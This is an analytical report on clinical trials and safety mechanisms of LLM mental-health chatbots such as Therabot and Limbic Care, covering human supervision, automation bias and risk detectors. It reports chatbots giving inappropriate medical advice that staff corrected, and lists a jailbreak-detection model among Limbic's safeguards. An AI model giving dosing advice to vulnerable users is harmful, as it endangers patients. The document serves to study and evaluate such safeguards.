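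The risk seems much lower when someone wants general information. Linardon reports that GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek answered parents' common questions about anorexia with 88% to 92% accuracy. The models still made some factual errors, and a parent could not easily have told which answers contained them. Diel and colleagues also conclude that chatbots may provide adequate initial support, and that the risks lie mainly in severe or rare conditions. This research gives little support for a rule that treats every conversation about low mood as equally dangerous. However, a product can safely apply a lighter rule only if it detects when a conversation about low mood has turned to something more serious.

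## Whether patients improve, and how closely the trials were supervised

A tool that rarely does harm is a treatment only if patients improve more than they would have without it. Most people who join a study of depression or anxiety improve somewhat whatever they receive. They tend to sign up when they feel worst and then return towards their usual state (regression to the mean). A trial therefore needs a comparison group, and the result depends heavily on what that group receives. Who read the conversations also matters, because a tool that worked while staff monitored it may work less well without supervision.

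### Therabot

The first published trial of an LLM therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder (persistent, excessive worry) or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to have access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it only in the first four, and the other 104 to a waiting list. Dartmouth funded the trial.

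The Therabot group improved significantly more than the waiting-list group in all three conditions, on questionnaires given after four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in symptoms of anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These percentages measure how much Therabot's users changed from the start of the trial, so they overstate Therabot's effect. If depression symptoms in the waiting-list group had fallen by 20% over the same period, for example, only 31 percentage points of the 51% reduction would be due to Therabot.

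The waiting list is also the kind of comparison the FDA's advisers had called too weak. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the app. Some of their improvement may have come from expecting to improve, or from spending that time writing about their problems. Jacobson called the results comparable to the best outpatient cognitive therapy, but nobody in the trial received that therapy, so he was comparing them with patients in other studies. Heinz and colleagues themselves recommend testing Therabot against an active alternative and against the same amount of in-person therapy.

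#### What the staff did

Therabot answered participants directly. If it detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. The researchers also evaluated the conversations and were ready to intervene, so participants were using a supervised service. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some in which Therabot gave medical advice. If the 2 a.m. user had been in the trial and Therabot had suggested restarting the drug at half the dose, staff might well have corrected the suggestion, though perhaps not before the user took the tablet.

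Those 28 occasions amount to about one for every four people who had the app, though only about one for every 900 of the roughly 26,000 messages participants sent. At the same rate per user, a company with 100,000 similar users would face about 26,000 such occasions in eight weeks and would need staff to deal with them. The counts don't show how many participants would have been harmed if staff had done nothing, or how many bad replies staff missed.

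Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, concluded in 2025 that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, because such a tool might encounter a wide range of dangerous situations. He said that a study team may have to intervene immediately. The trial is therefore evidence for AI treatment with staff standing by, and people who cite it in support of unsupervised apps leave out the supervision participants received.

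#### Since the trial

In August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved studies, and Heinz told Valley News (2026) that he couldn't say when or whether it would reach the market. He doubted that the FDA would ever approve it, because the agency is used to products that stay the same. The FDA's discussion paper of that month tries to address this problem. Two unrelated products, one of them a wellness app, are also called Therabot, and the Dartmouth trial provides no evidence for either.

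Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several further trials in different clinical settings are finishing or about to start. In an article listed by the Geisel School of Medicine, Heinz has described pilot studies in people who use cannabis and also have anxiety and depression. The newspaper Dawn reported that the team also planned to compare Therabot with conventional therapies, a comparison needed to test Jacobson's claim. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the tool into use under clinical standards for monitoring, so they now have a financial interest in the results of the later trials.

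Heinz also said that some participants had formed a bond with Therabot and were disappointed when the trial ended, so each study now finishes with a formal hand-off. Participants used Therabot more at times such as the middle of the night. Dominic Candido, a psychologist who was not involved in the project, worries that patients will learn to depend on a tool that is available at any hour. Eight weeks is too short to find out whether they do.

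### Limbic's trial of single sessions

The *Nature Medicine* study that Limbic can offer the FDA in support of Unpacked measured the quality of therapy sessions and not, in its randomised part, whether anyone recovered. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, assigned 227 people to a live, unscripted session with one of three kinds of therapist:

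- a licensed human CBT therapist;
- an ordinary LLM (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3);
- the same LLM with the Limbic Layer, software that the company adds to guide the model's clinical reasoning.

Twenty-two clinicians then read anonymised transcripts, without being told who or what had conducted each session, and scored them on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT. LLMs with Limbic's software scored 43% higher on average than the same LLMs without it, and higher than the human therapists. The improvement was similar for all four LLMs. But the ratings that the people who had the sessions gave Limbic's AI and the human therapists did not differ significantly.

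This is good evidence that the added software makes an LLM conduct a session more like a CBT therapist. Hiding the therapist's identity prevented the clinicians from marking down AI on principle, although an experienced reader may recognise an LLM's style. The clinicians judged text, which leaves out tone of voice and silence. Several of the researchers, including Max Rollwage, work for Limbic.

Raters look for things like a clear structure, empathy and questions that help patients examine their own thoughts, so the result is not evidence of recovery. Recovery depends largely on what happens in the following weeks, such as whether the patient tries the exercise, comes back for another session, sleeps better or loses their job. The AI could get very high marks for skilfully helping the 2 a.m. user question the belief that they are a burden, and the user could still become steadily more ill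 without the medication.

Ratings of AI therapists also vary between studies. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which a chatbot was rated less favorably on clinicians' standard scale. It showed remarkable empathy but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the individual.

#### The 19,674 conversations

Rollwage and colleagues measured recovery in a second analysis of 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Some were North Americans using a publicly available version for wellbeing, and others were NHS patients using the app alongside treatment from a human therapist. The Limbic Layer does little during casual chat and much more during a structured session, so users' exposure to it varied. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the highest exposure recovered, compared with 33% of those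 with lower exposure.

These users got more of the Limbic Layer by choosing structured sessions rather than by being assigned to high exposure. People with the energy and motivation to choose those sessions may have been more likely to recover anyway. Someone whose depression is lifting may also find it easier to complete a session, in which case recovery would be increasing exposure. The NHS patients also had a therapist throughout, so their recoveries can't be attributed to the app alone.

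### Limbic's app with a therapist and without one

Two other Limbic studies come closer to testing what a clinician adds, because they involved the same app, Limbic Care, in very different settings.

#### With a therapist, in the NHS

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, by Habicht, Dina and colleagues, followed 244 patients in five NHS Talking Therapies services whose CBT groups started between October 2023 and January 2024. A clinician led every session, usually six in all, and assigned exercises to do between sessions. The 150 patients who signed up for the app did the exercises in conversation with it, and the other 94 used ordinary worksheets. Automated checks screened the app's conversations, and Limbic's research team also monitored them.

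The app's users attended more sessions, dropped out less and were more likely to recover. The NHS counts patients as recovered when their score falls from at or above the clinical threshold to below it. The threshold is 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and 8 on the GAD-7, the equivalent for anxiety. Because a drop from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 can count as recovery, the NHS also measures "reliable" improvement, a fall of at least six points on the PHQ-9 or four on the GAD-7. The app's users did better on that measure too.

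A serious weakness is that patients decided for themselves whether to use the app. People who install an app in the first week of treatment are probably also more likely to attend in the fifth. Habicht and colleagues argue correctly that the sessions and materials were otherwise the same, but the patients who used the app differed from those who didn't. Six of the seven researchers worked at Limbic, and the seventh worked for the organisation that ran the services.

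#### Without a therapist, against a workbook

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial by Limbic, in which people used the app on their own. The researchers recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores through Prolific. For six weeks in the summer of 2024, they gave 322 of them access to Limbic Care and the other 218 a digital workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises as plain text and pictures. The analysis left out nine workbook users who had also been exposed to the app.

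No clinician guided anyone in either group. The app screened messages and replies automatically and directed users to crisis resources if it detected danger. Researchers read participants' weekly reports of new health problems so that they could refer anyone in serious trouble for help, which they never needed to do. Participants had much less oversight than Therabot's users, though more than the public has.

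| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Digital workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 61 | 16 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7, out of 21) | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9, out of 27) | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |
| Participants reporting any new health problem | 37% | 38% |

McFadyen and colleagues expected the app to reduce symptoms more than the workbook, but it did not, although people used it nearly four times as long. A further statistical analysis favoured "no difference" over "a difference" by about six to one. The trial had no untreated group, so both tools may have helped equally or both may have done little. Sixteen minutes with a workbook seems short for a fall of almost three points, so regression to the mean is a likely explanation for much of it. McFadyen and colleagues counter that the falls were larger than those usually seen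 in people on waiting lists, and that people who used either tool more improved faster. More motivated people might both use a tool more and improve faster.

The company now places its hopes in "guided sessions", the part of the app most like a meeting with a therapist. Participants who chose these sessions improved more in anxiety and general wellbeing, but again, because they chose them, the sessions may not have caused the difference. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary on Limbic's website, also reported an effect on depression, which the published analysis did not find. Limbic also wrote the workbook, but it probably didn't make the workbook weak to flatter the app, since the workbook did as well as the app.

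To decide how many people the trial needed, McFadyen and colleagues had used records of 240 NHS patients, in which anxiety improved by 0.8 points more among those who had installed the app than among those who hadn't. That advantage disappeared in the trial, which assigned the app at random. The existing data fit two explanations. One is self-selection, meaning that the NHS patients who installed the app were going to do better anyway. The other, which McFadyen and colleagues suggest, is that the app works when a therapist directs patients to the right exercises.

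#### Who could not take part

The workbook trial excluded anyone who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, anyone already in therapy, and anyone whose psychiatric medication had changed in the previous eight weeks. It also excluded heavy drinkers and frequent drug users. The 2 a.m. user, who has just stopped taking their medication, could not have joined. It was reasonable to exclude such people from an experiment without a clinician, but the finding that the app was as safe as a workbook therefore applies only to people at fairly low risk. People at higher risk can still use an app that is on public sale.

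Even for low-risk users, 322 people are too few to rule out rare serious events. If none occurred in a group that size, the true rate could still be nearly one in a hundred. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that services with long waiting lists could use the app without intensive clinical supervision. That is plausible for patients like those in the trial, but waiting lists for therapy also include people who were excluded from it.

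### A therapy app against ChatGPT

Most people who seek support from AI use a general-purpose chatbot, so a purpose-built app should be better than ChatGPT. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this over three weeks with 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment. Forty-four had sessions with ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy, in which the patient works out small practical steps towards a goal. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires.

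No human monitored either chatbot. ChatMind sent users to a national helpline if it detected language about suicide or self-harm. The researchers relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards for the other group. They report no safety incidents.

Both chatbots reduced PHQ-9 depression scores by a little under half a standard deviation more than questionnaires alone. Neither showed a significant effect on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and wellbeing. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and 39% of its users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. The trial was a small pilot that could easily have missed a modest difference between the two chatbots. The researchers recruited partly through another app from ChatMind's parent company, whose users may like apps more than most people do.

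Given this result, companies that sell therapy apps need to show that their products work better than a free chatbot. People who believe that AI helps only under supervision need to explain why depression fell when no staff were reading the messages. They could attribute the drop to the weak comparison group, but that objection would also apply to Therabot's result.

### The wider evidence

Reviews that pool many trials find a small benefit. The largest pooled analysis described in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* covered 18 studies published between 2016 and 2024, with 3,477 participants in total. Depression fell by 0.26 of a standard deviation more in the chatbot groups than in the comparison groups, and anxiety by 0.19 more. In Limbic's workbook trial, PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about five. In a similar group, the difference in depression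 would average a little over one point, far below the six points that the NHS counts as reliable improvement for one patient. Some people could still have improved a great deal.

Many of those chatbots followed scripts, so the figures are only a rough guide to LLM tools. The comparison groups ranged from waiting lists to self-help books. Suhas and colleagues, who cite the same analysis, report that the benefits peaked at about eight weeks and that no substantial effect remained after three months. Therabot's trial ended at eight weeks and the other two randomised treatment trials ended sooner, so none could have detected such a decline.

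Newer reviews show that there is little direct evidence about LLMs. Of the 55 papers that Bucher and colleagues reviewed, four assessed outcomes related to treatment, and two of those included diagnosed patients. In *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) searched nine databases up to August 2026 and found ten suitable studies. Not all results are favourable; in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, Shroff (2026) reports that a chatbot did not help people with these conditions during pregnancy or after birth.

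The most thorough recent review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), examined 66 studies. Its meta-analysis pooled how accurately LLMs screen for conditions such as depression, and did not measure whether patients improved. GPT-4 detected 83% of cases on average, but results varied so much that the rate in a new setting could be almost anything. Only seven of the studies collected new data as people used the LLM; the rest relied on invented cases or old records. Leung and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use, particularly for therapy or in a crisis. They excluded LLMs specially trained for mental health, so their conclusion applies more to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT than to Therabot.

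#### The 16% figure

Writers often say that only 16% of LLM chatbots for mental health have had rigorous clinical testing. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) calls the number a slogan and traces its popularity to the opening of an April 2026 paper by Suhas and colleagues. That paper takes the number from a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues, apparently the same review of 160 chatbot studies that *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* cites.

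In their opening sentence, Suhas and colleagues present the 16% figure as the proportion of *interventions* that have undergone "rigorous" testing. Further into the paper, they describe it as the proportion of *studies* that tested clinical efficacy, which was 16% for LLM-based chatbots and 50% for rule-based ones. These measures differ because one chatbot can be the subject of five studies, four of which examine whether people like it. Most products on sale have never been studied, so the share tested in a clinical trial is probably well below 16%.

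A low percentage is also normal for a new technology, because researchers check whether a tool works at all before they pay for a trial. The figure describes research up to about 2024, before the Therabot results came out. It doesn't mean that 84% of tools failed, since an untested tool may work well.

Suhas and colleagues also quote a different 16% figure, more relevant to supervision, from a review by Gaus and colleagues that included 114 studies of tools for clients. Only 16% of those studies screened the model's output for potentially harmful replies, and 18% had a procedure for detecting acute risks such as self-harm. In most of the studies, a dangerous reply could therefore have gone unrecorded. Therabot's trial was unusual in using human staff for both screening and risk detection.

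### Separating the tool from the supervision

The four studies that measured symptoms differ in oversight, but they differ just as much in what they compared the AI with.

| Study | Human oversight | Comparison | Effect on symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot (Heinz and colleagues) | Staff evaluated conversations and intervened | Waiting list | Clearly better |
| Limbic Care in the NHS (Habicht and colleagues) | Clinician-led group therapy | Patients who declined the app | Better, but patients chose their group |
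| Limbic Care alone (McFadyen and colleagues) | Weekly check of reported health problems | Workbook with the same content | No difference |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT (Kuta and colleagues) | None | Questionnaires only | Better on one of two depression measures |

The two studies with the most human involvement had the best results, but we can't tell from these studies whether the oversight, the choice of comparison group or the amount of use was the reason. In the three randomised trials, the AI did better than the comparison group on at least one measure of depression in the two where that group received no treatment, and no better in the one where it received a workbook. Therabot's users also spent about six times as long with their tool as Limbic Care's users did.

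Staff dealt with 28 problems during the Therabot trial, so it does not show that a similar app would be safe without them. The trial also did not test whether patients improved because clinicians were watching. By intervening, staff may have prevented a tragedy while adding almost nothing to the average improvement, since most participants probably never needed their help.

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign both the tool and the supervision. A suitable trial would have four groups: a workbook alone, a workbook with a clinician, an AI tool alone, and the AI tool with a clinician. The clinician would do the same job in both supervised groups, reading what patients wrote each week and phoning those who seemed to be getting worse. The AI tool's model, system prompt and automated checks would stay the same throughout. If patients improved more with a clinician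 whichever tool they used, human attention would be the likely reason. If the clinician made a difference only for patients using the AI tool, then the AI itself would need supervision.

The groups without a clinician raise an ethical problem, because the trial should include people like the 2 a.m. user, and researchers cannot leave them in danger. A separate safety team could read those groups' conversations and step in only when someone's life was at risk. It would also record every lesser problem that a supervising clinician would have acted on. Researchers would tell all four groups that somebody might read what they wrote, so that feeling watched could not explain a difference between them. They would measure symptoms for at least six months, because earlier benefits had faded by three months.

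Such a trial is affordable if the aim is to measure improvement. About 230 people with a clinician and 230 without would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.26 of a standard deviation. Testing whether the clinician matters more for the AI tool than for the workbook would take about four times as many people. Serious harm is much harder to study. If supervision cut the rate of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 patients to one in 2,000, researchers would need roughly 47,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. No one is likely to fund a trial that large, so the safety team's record of lesser problems would be the trial's most useful evidence on harm.

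## Whether clinicians or automated checks catch dangerous replies

Prior approval relies on a clinician to stop bad replies, unsupervised products rely on software, and supervised services rely on both. Few researchers have measured how well either works in mental-health care. The closest studies have clear gaps, but they give a fair idea of which dangers clinicians and software are each likely to miss.

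### The reading that prior approval requires

Suppose 200 patients each send 20 messages a day and the AI drafts a reply to each one. At 30 seconds a reply, clinicians would need about 33 hours to read one day's 4,000 drafts. The service would need more than four clinicians who each spent an eight-hour shift reading 960 drafts and doing nothing else. Some of them would have to work at night so that users who write at 2 a.m. get a prompt reply.

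Thirty seconds is enough to review a short chat reply but not a long one. For *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) collected replies for internet-based CBT, in which patients take an online course and exchange written messages with a therapist. The LLM's replies were typically almost 1,700 characters long, which takes over a minute to read carefully. Psychologists needed 15 to 25 minutes to answer each such message by hand. Prior approval suits this kind of treatment much better than live chat, because patients already expect to wait, and a therapist who spent five minutes correcting a draft would still save at least ten.

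It is uncertain whether therapists would save that much time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from general medicine in which LLMs drafted answers to patients. In live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, those who did nearly always had to edit them, and time savings were inconsistent.

Constant editing is inefficient, but it shows that clinicians are reading the drafts. A tool whose drafts are nearly always good may be harder to supervise. In the Therabot trial, staff corrected about one reply for every 2,000 messages participants sent. At that rate, a clinician who approved 960 drafts a shift would see one that needed correcting about once every two shifts.

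### How well clinicians review AI text

Lamm and colleagues tested whether clinicians could tell AI replies from human ones, and which they preferred. Fifty-four clinicians, most of them in Denmark and Sweden, judged answers to five invented messages from patients with functional somatic disorder (persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better). Each message had one answer from a psychologist and one from Llama 3.1, and the clinicians did not know which was which. On average, they rated the overall quality of the AI's answers 4.00 out of 5 and the psychologists' 3.96. They recognised 63% of the AI's answers as AI, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

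The clinicians' written comments were less favourable than their scores. They often found the AI's answers polished but generic, and sometimes too comforting. Some worried that the advice could reinforce avoidance, the habit of staying away from uncomfortable things, which CBT tries to break. An answer can therefore score well with experienced clinicians and still work against the treatment. A clinician who could only approve or reject such an answer might well have approved it.

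Lamm and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their experiment shows that clinicians like the drafts but does not show whether they would stop a dangerous one. Better evidence on missed errors comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information against it, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them. A clinician who approved a draft telling the 2 a.m. user to restart at half the dose might be making an error of commission, while approving a kindly worded draft that never mentions the medication would be an error of omission.

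The experiment closest to mental-health practice concerns the diagnosis of autism in children. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested it, but only 40.0% of the time when the AI was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right.

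*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment that found a much larger effect among radiologists. Twenty-seven of them read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong on purpose. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

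Judging a draft reply is a different task from reading a scan, so the drop may not be the same size in therapy. But the ten correct suggestions closely resemble an approval queue, where a clinician may see a thousand good drafts before a bad one.

Distrust of AI doesn't solve the problem of clinicians missing dangerous replies. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of notes about a hypothetical patient with depression. They rated a summary lower when they believed AI had written it, whether or not its information was correct. Reviewers with this bias might reject more drafts, including many good ones, without getting better at finding dangerous ones.

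The design of the queue probably matters as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approving a draft usually takes one click, while correcting it means rewriting a paragraph. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to draft clinical documents, respondents checked about 70% of the drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. The survey couldn't distinguish carelessness from a sensible choice to skim only the passages that rarely go wrong, which some respondents may have made.

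Human review can also work very well. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes had too many errors for reviewers to become complacent, and doctors correcting notes of their own appointments remember what the patient said. Even then, reviewers may struggle to notice what a note leaves out. A therapist who has treated the 2 a.m. user for a year has similar knowledge and may wonder why the draft ignores the tablets, but a stranger clearing the queue has little reason to.

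### How Limbic's automated checks work

Software applies the same check to the 960th draft as to the first. Limbic has published the design behind its AI therapist in unusual detail, and Innolitics explains how Unpacked, the telephone version, handles each message:

1. **Screening the message.** A separate model classifies what the patient has just said, looking for suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others.
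2. **Routing risk to a person.** If that model flags the message, the software passes the patient to a human instead of the LLM. The supervising clinician receives safety alerts in real time.
3. **Constraining the prompt.** If it finds no risk, other models estimate the patient's state, such as which unhelpful thoughts or emotions are present, and a decision tree based on a CBT manual chooses the next step. The software turns this into narrow instructions for the LLM.
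4. **Checking the draft reply.** Before the patient hears the reply, further models check that it is safe and clinically sound and that the LLM followed its instructions.

If the screening model flagged the 2 a.m. message, a person would deal with it. Otherwise, the rest of the system would probably treat it as ordinary low mood. The last check could still block a reply that recommended a dose, because one of its models looks for harmful advice and breaches of medical-device rules. It would be much less likely to catch a sympathetic reply that ignored the medication, because nothing in the wording would be harmful.

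Other developers combine the same parts differently. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Clare R, another chatbot, deliberately flags too much and leaves humans to sort the results. When a user mentions suicide, a third system bypasses ChatGPT and shows a scripted reply with crisis lines. The fixed script rules out a dangerous reply, but it may abruptly end a useful conversation with someone describing an attempt from years ago.

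*Beyond Simulations*, a study of 20,000 real conversations, supports keeping the check separate from the LLM for that reason. The LLM can keep discussing the past attempt while an independent classifier decides whether to show crisis information. The study also warns against judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline number, because a good therapeutic reply may not need one.

### What an F1 score leaves out

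Innolitics lists test scores for Limbic's separate models, taken from the *Nature Medicine* study by Rollwage and colleagues. Five of them relate most directly to safety.

| Model | What it looks for | Size of dataset | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk detection | Suicidal thoughts, or risk of abuse to others, in the patient's message | 2,626 | 0.69 |
| Sensitive topics | Any of 18 subjects that need special care | 284 | 0.63 |
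| Jailbreak detection | Attempts to get round the tool's limits, or off-topic talk | 546 | 0.84 |
| Safety of output | Draft replies that are harmful or break device rules | 1,400 | 0.73 |
| Therapy adherence | Whether a draft continues the treatment or stops it | 26,000 | 0.59 |

Innolitics notes that the datasets appear to include examples that Limbic used to tune the models, so the number of messages in the actual tests was probably smaller. The scores also need some unpacking, because F1 combines two quite different measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that show real risk. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of messages with real risk that the detector flags. The formula is:

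F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose one detector flags messages freely, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.93, and another flags them sparingly, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.55. Both have an F1 of 0.69. For every 100 messages that show real risk, their results would be:

| | Flags freely | Flags sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Real risks caught | 93 | 55 |
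| Real risks missed | 7 | 45 |
| False alarms | 76 | 4 |

An on-call clinician would prefer the sparing detector, but a patient at risk would be far safer with the other. Limbic's detector could resemble either or fall somewhere in between. Services and regulators should ask for its recall to find out how many people at risk it misses.

### How many alerts would be real

F1 also depends on how common real risk is in the test, and tests often contain much more of it than ordinary use does. For example, if 1% of 10,000 messages show real risk, a detector with 90% sensitivity catches 90 of the 100 real risks and misses 10. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 safe messages, or 495. Clinicians therefore receive 585 alerts, fewer than one in six of them real.

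This detector has an F1 of 0.26. If half the messages in the test had shown real risk, it would have scored 0.92. Limbic's 0.69 could therefore be a poor result or a very good one, depending on the share of risky messages in the dataset.

For the service with 200 patients and 4,000 messages a day, the same rates would produce 234 alerts a day, of which 36 would be real, and four missed messages. If a clinician spent five minutes reading the conversation behind each alert and deciding whether to phone, the alerts would take 19.5 hours a day. That is less than the 33 hours needed to read every draft, but it would save less time than supporters of supervised services hope for. Raising specificity to 99% would reduce the number of alerts to about 76 a day, almost half of them real.

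Careful selection of patients increases the share of alerts that are false. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders from Unpacked, according to Innolitics. That should reduce the number of emergencies, but the remaining patients will still say ambiguous things. If only one message in 1,000 showed real risk, the original detector would raise about 203 alerts a day in the same service, and fewer than one in 50 would be real. A tired clinician could easily start dismissing alerts unread.

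A detector that misses one worrying message from a patient in danger may still catch another, since the patient may send several. If it missed one message in ten and its errors were independent, it would miss three in a row only once in 1,000 times. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a patient who hints at danger once will often keep hinting, and wording that gets past the detector once may do so again.

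### How well LLMs recognise risk

In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse. They turned each person's answers into a short case description and gave it to two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models identified the kind of risk in every case, but they agreed less often with the person's own rating of its severity.

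| Kind of risk | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 80% | 78% |
| Partner violence | 88% | 86% |
| Substance misuse | 83% | 79% |

The perfect score for identifying risk is weak evidence of how well the models would identify it in a live service, because the case descriptions stated the danger openly (one woman "has made vague plans for suicide") and each contained only one kind of risk. Every description was also based on a risky experience, so the test could not measure how often the models raise false alarms in ordinary conversation.

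The severity ratings are harder to interpret. Vowels and colleagues compared the models' ratings with those of the people who had lived through the events, rather than with clinicians' ratings, partly because clinicians' predictions of suicide are only modestly accurate. That is reasonable, but someone in a crisis may misjudge how much danger they are in. The percentages also don't show whether the models rated the risk too high or too low, and rating it too low is the error that can leave a patient without help.

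Risk is harder to detect when it emerges over a conversation. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that Amanda, a therapy chatbot, detected risk in fewer than half of the cases a human coder identified. The team therefore added a second model to monitor the conversation for risk and a third to ask a fixed set of risk questions when the second detected any. Research assistants then tested the system by playing 40 of the survey participants. It asked every required question in the suicide and self-harm cases, 95% in the partner-violence cases and 87% in the substance-misuse cases.

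A clinician could easily overlook these omissions in a summary. One simulated user felt unsafe with a partner, and the chatbot began offering support before it had finished asking about the danger. Others mentioned that they no longer used drugs or alcohol, and the chatbot sometimes failed to ask when they had stopped. If it made a similar omission with the 2 a.m. user, nobody would know whether the user took the last tablet yesterday or three weeks ago.

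*Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, from August 2026, concludes that LLMs are not yet reliable enough to detect crises on their own. It cites a test on Chinese social media in which models trained specifically to detect suicide risk did better than LLMs that were only prompted. Newer LLMs may have narrowed that gap, since OpenAI's later models recognised a crisis better than GPT-4o in the Keemans' tests. Developers still have good reason to train a separate detector instead of only prompting the chatbot to detect danger.

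### Rules that clinicians can check

A detector of this kind usually gives a score without a reason, so a clinician who disagrees with it can't tell what went wrong. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to fix this with explicit rules. The research team drafted four rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them:

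- If the patient is in crisis, or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
- If the patient's condition is of at least moderate severity, the reply must refer them to a licensed professional.
- The reply must never give a dose, or instructions for taking, a medication that it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not set a numerical target or approve of the behaviour.

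An LLM reads the patient's message and the draft reply and answers fifteen factual questions, such as whether the patient has mentioned a lethal method. A text search checks a sixteenth, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. Ordinary software then applies the rules to these facts. It can pass the reply, add a line that refers the patient to a professional, or replace the reply. When the LLM can't establish a fact, the software assumes the more dangerous possibility.

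Lyu and colleagues compared this system with a "judge", the same LLM working directly from the text of the rules. The two reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations (35%).

| | Checkable rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| False crisis alarms, out of 81 | 39 | 23 |
| Missed crisis cases, out of 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Replies blocked in 50 plainly harmless conversations | 22 | 4 |
| Demands for a crisis number in 65 replies that already had one | 0 | 55 |

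The judge raised fewer false alarms, but it flagged 55 replies for lacking a crisis number when they already contained one (last row). When the researchers asked the same LLM only whether those replies contained a crisis resource, it answered yes for 54 of them. An LLM can evidently get a fact right and then misapply a simple rule to it, which is a strong argument for letting ordinary software apply the rule. Thirteen crisis cases are too few to show which system misses more.

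The clinicians also disagreed with each other. They gave the same answer on the crisis-resource rule for 80 of 94 messages. When their overall labels for a message differed, the researchers usually adopted the more experienced trainee's label. Some of the systems' apparent errors may therefore be answers that another clinician would have agreed with.

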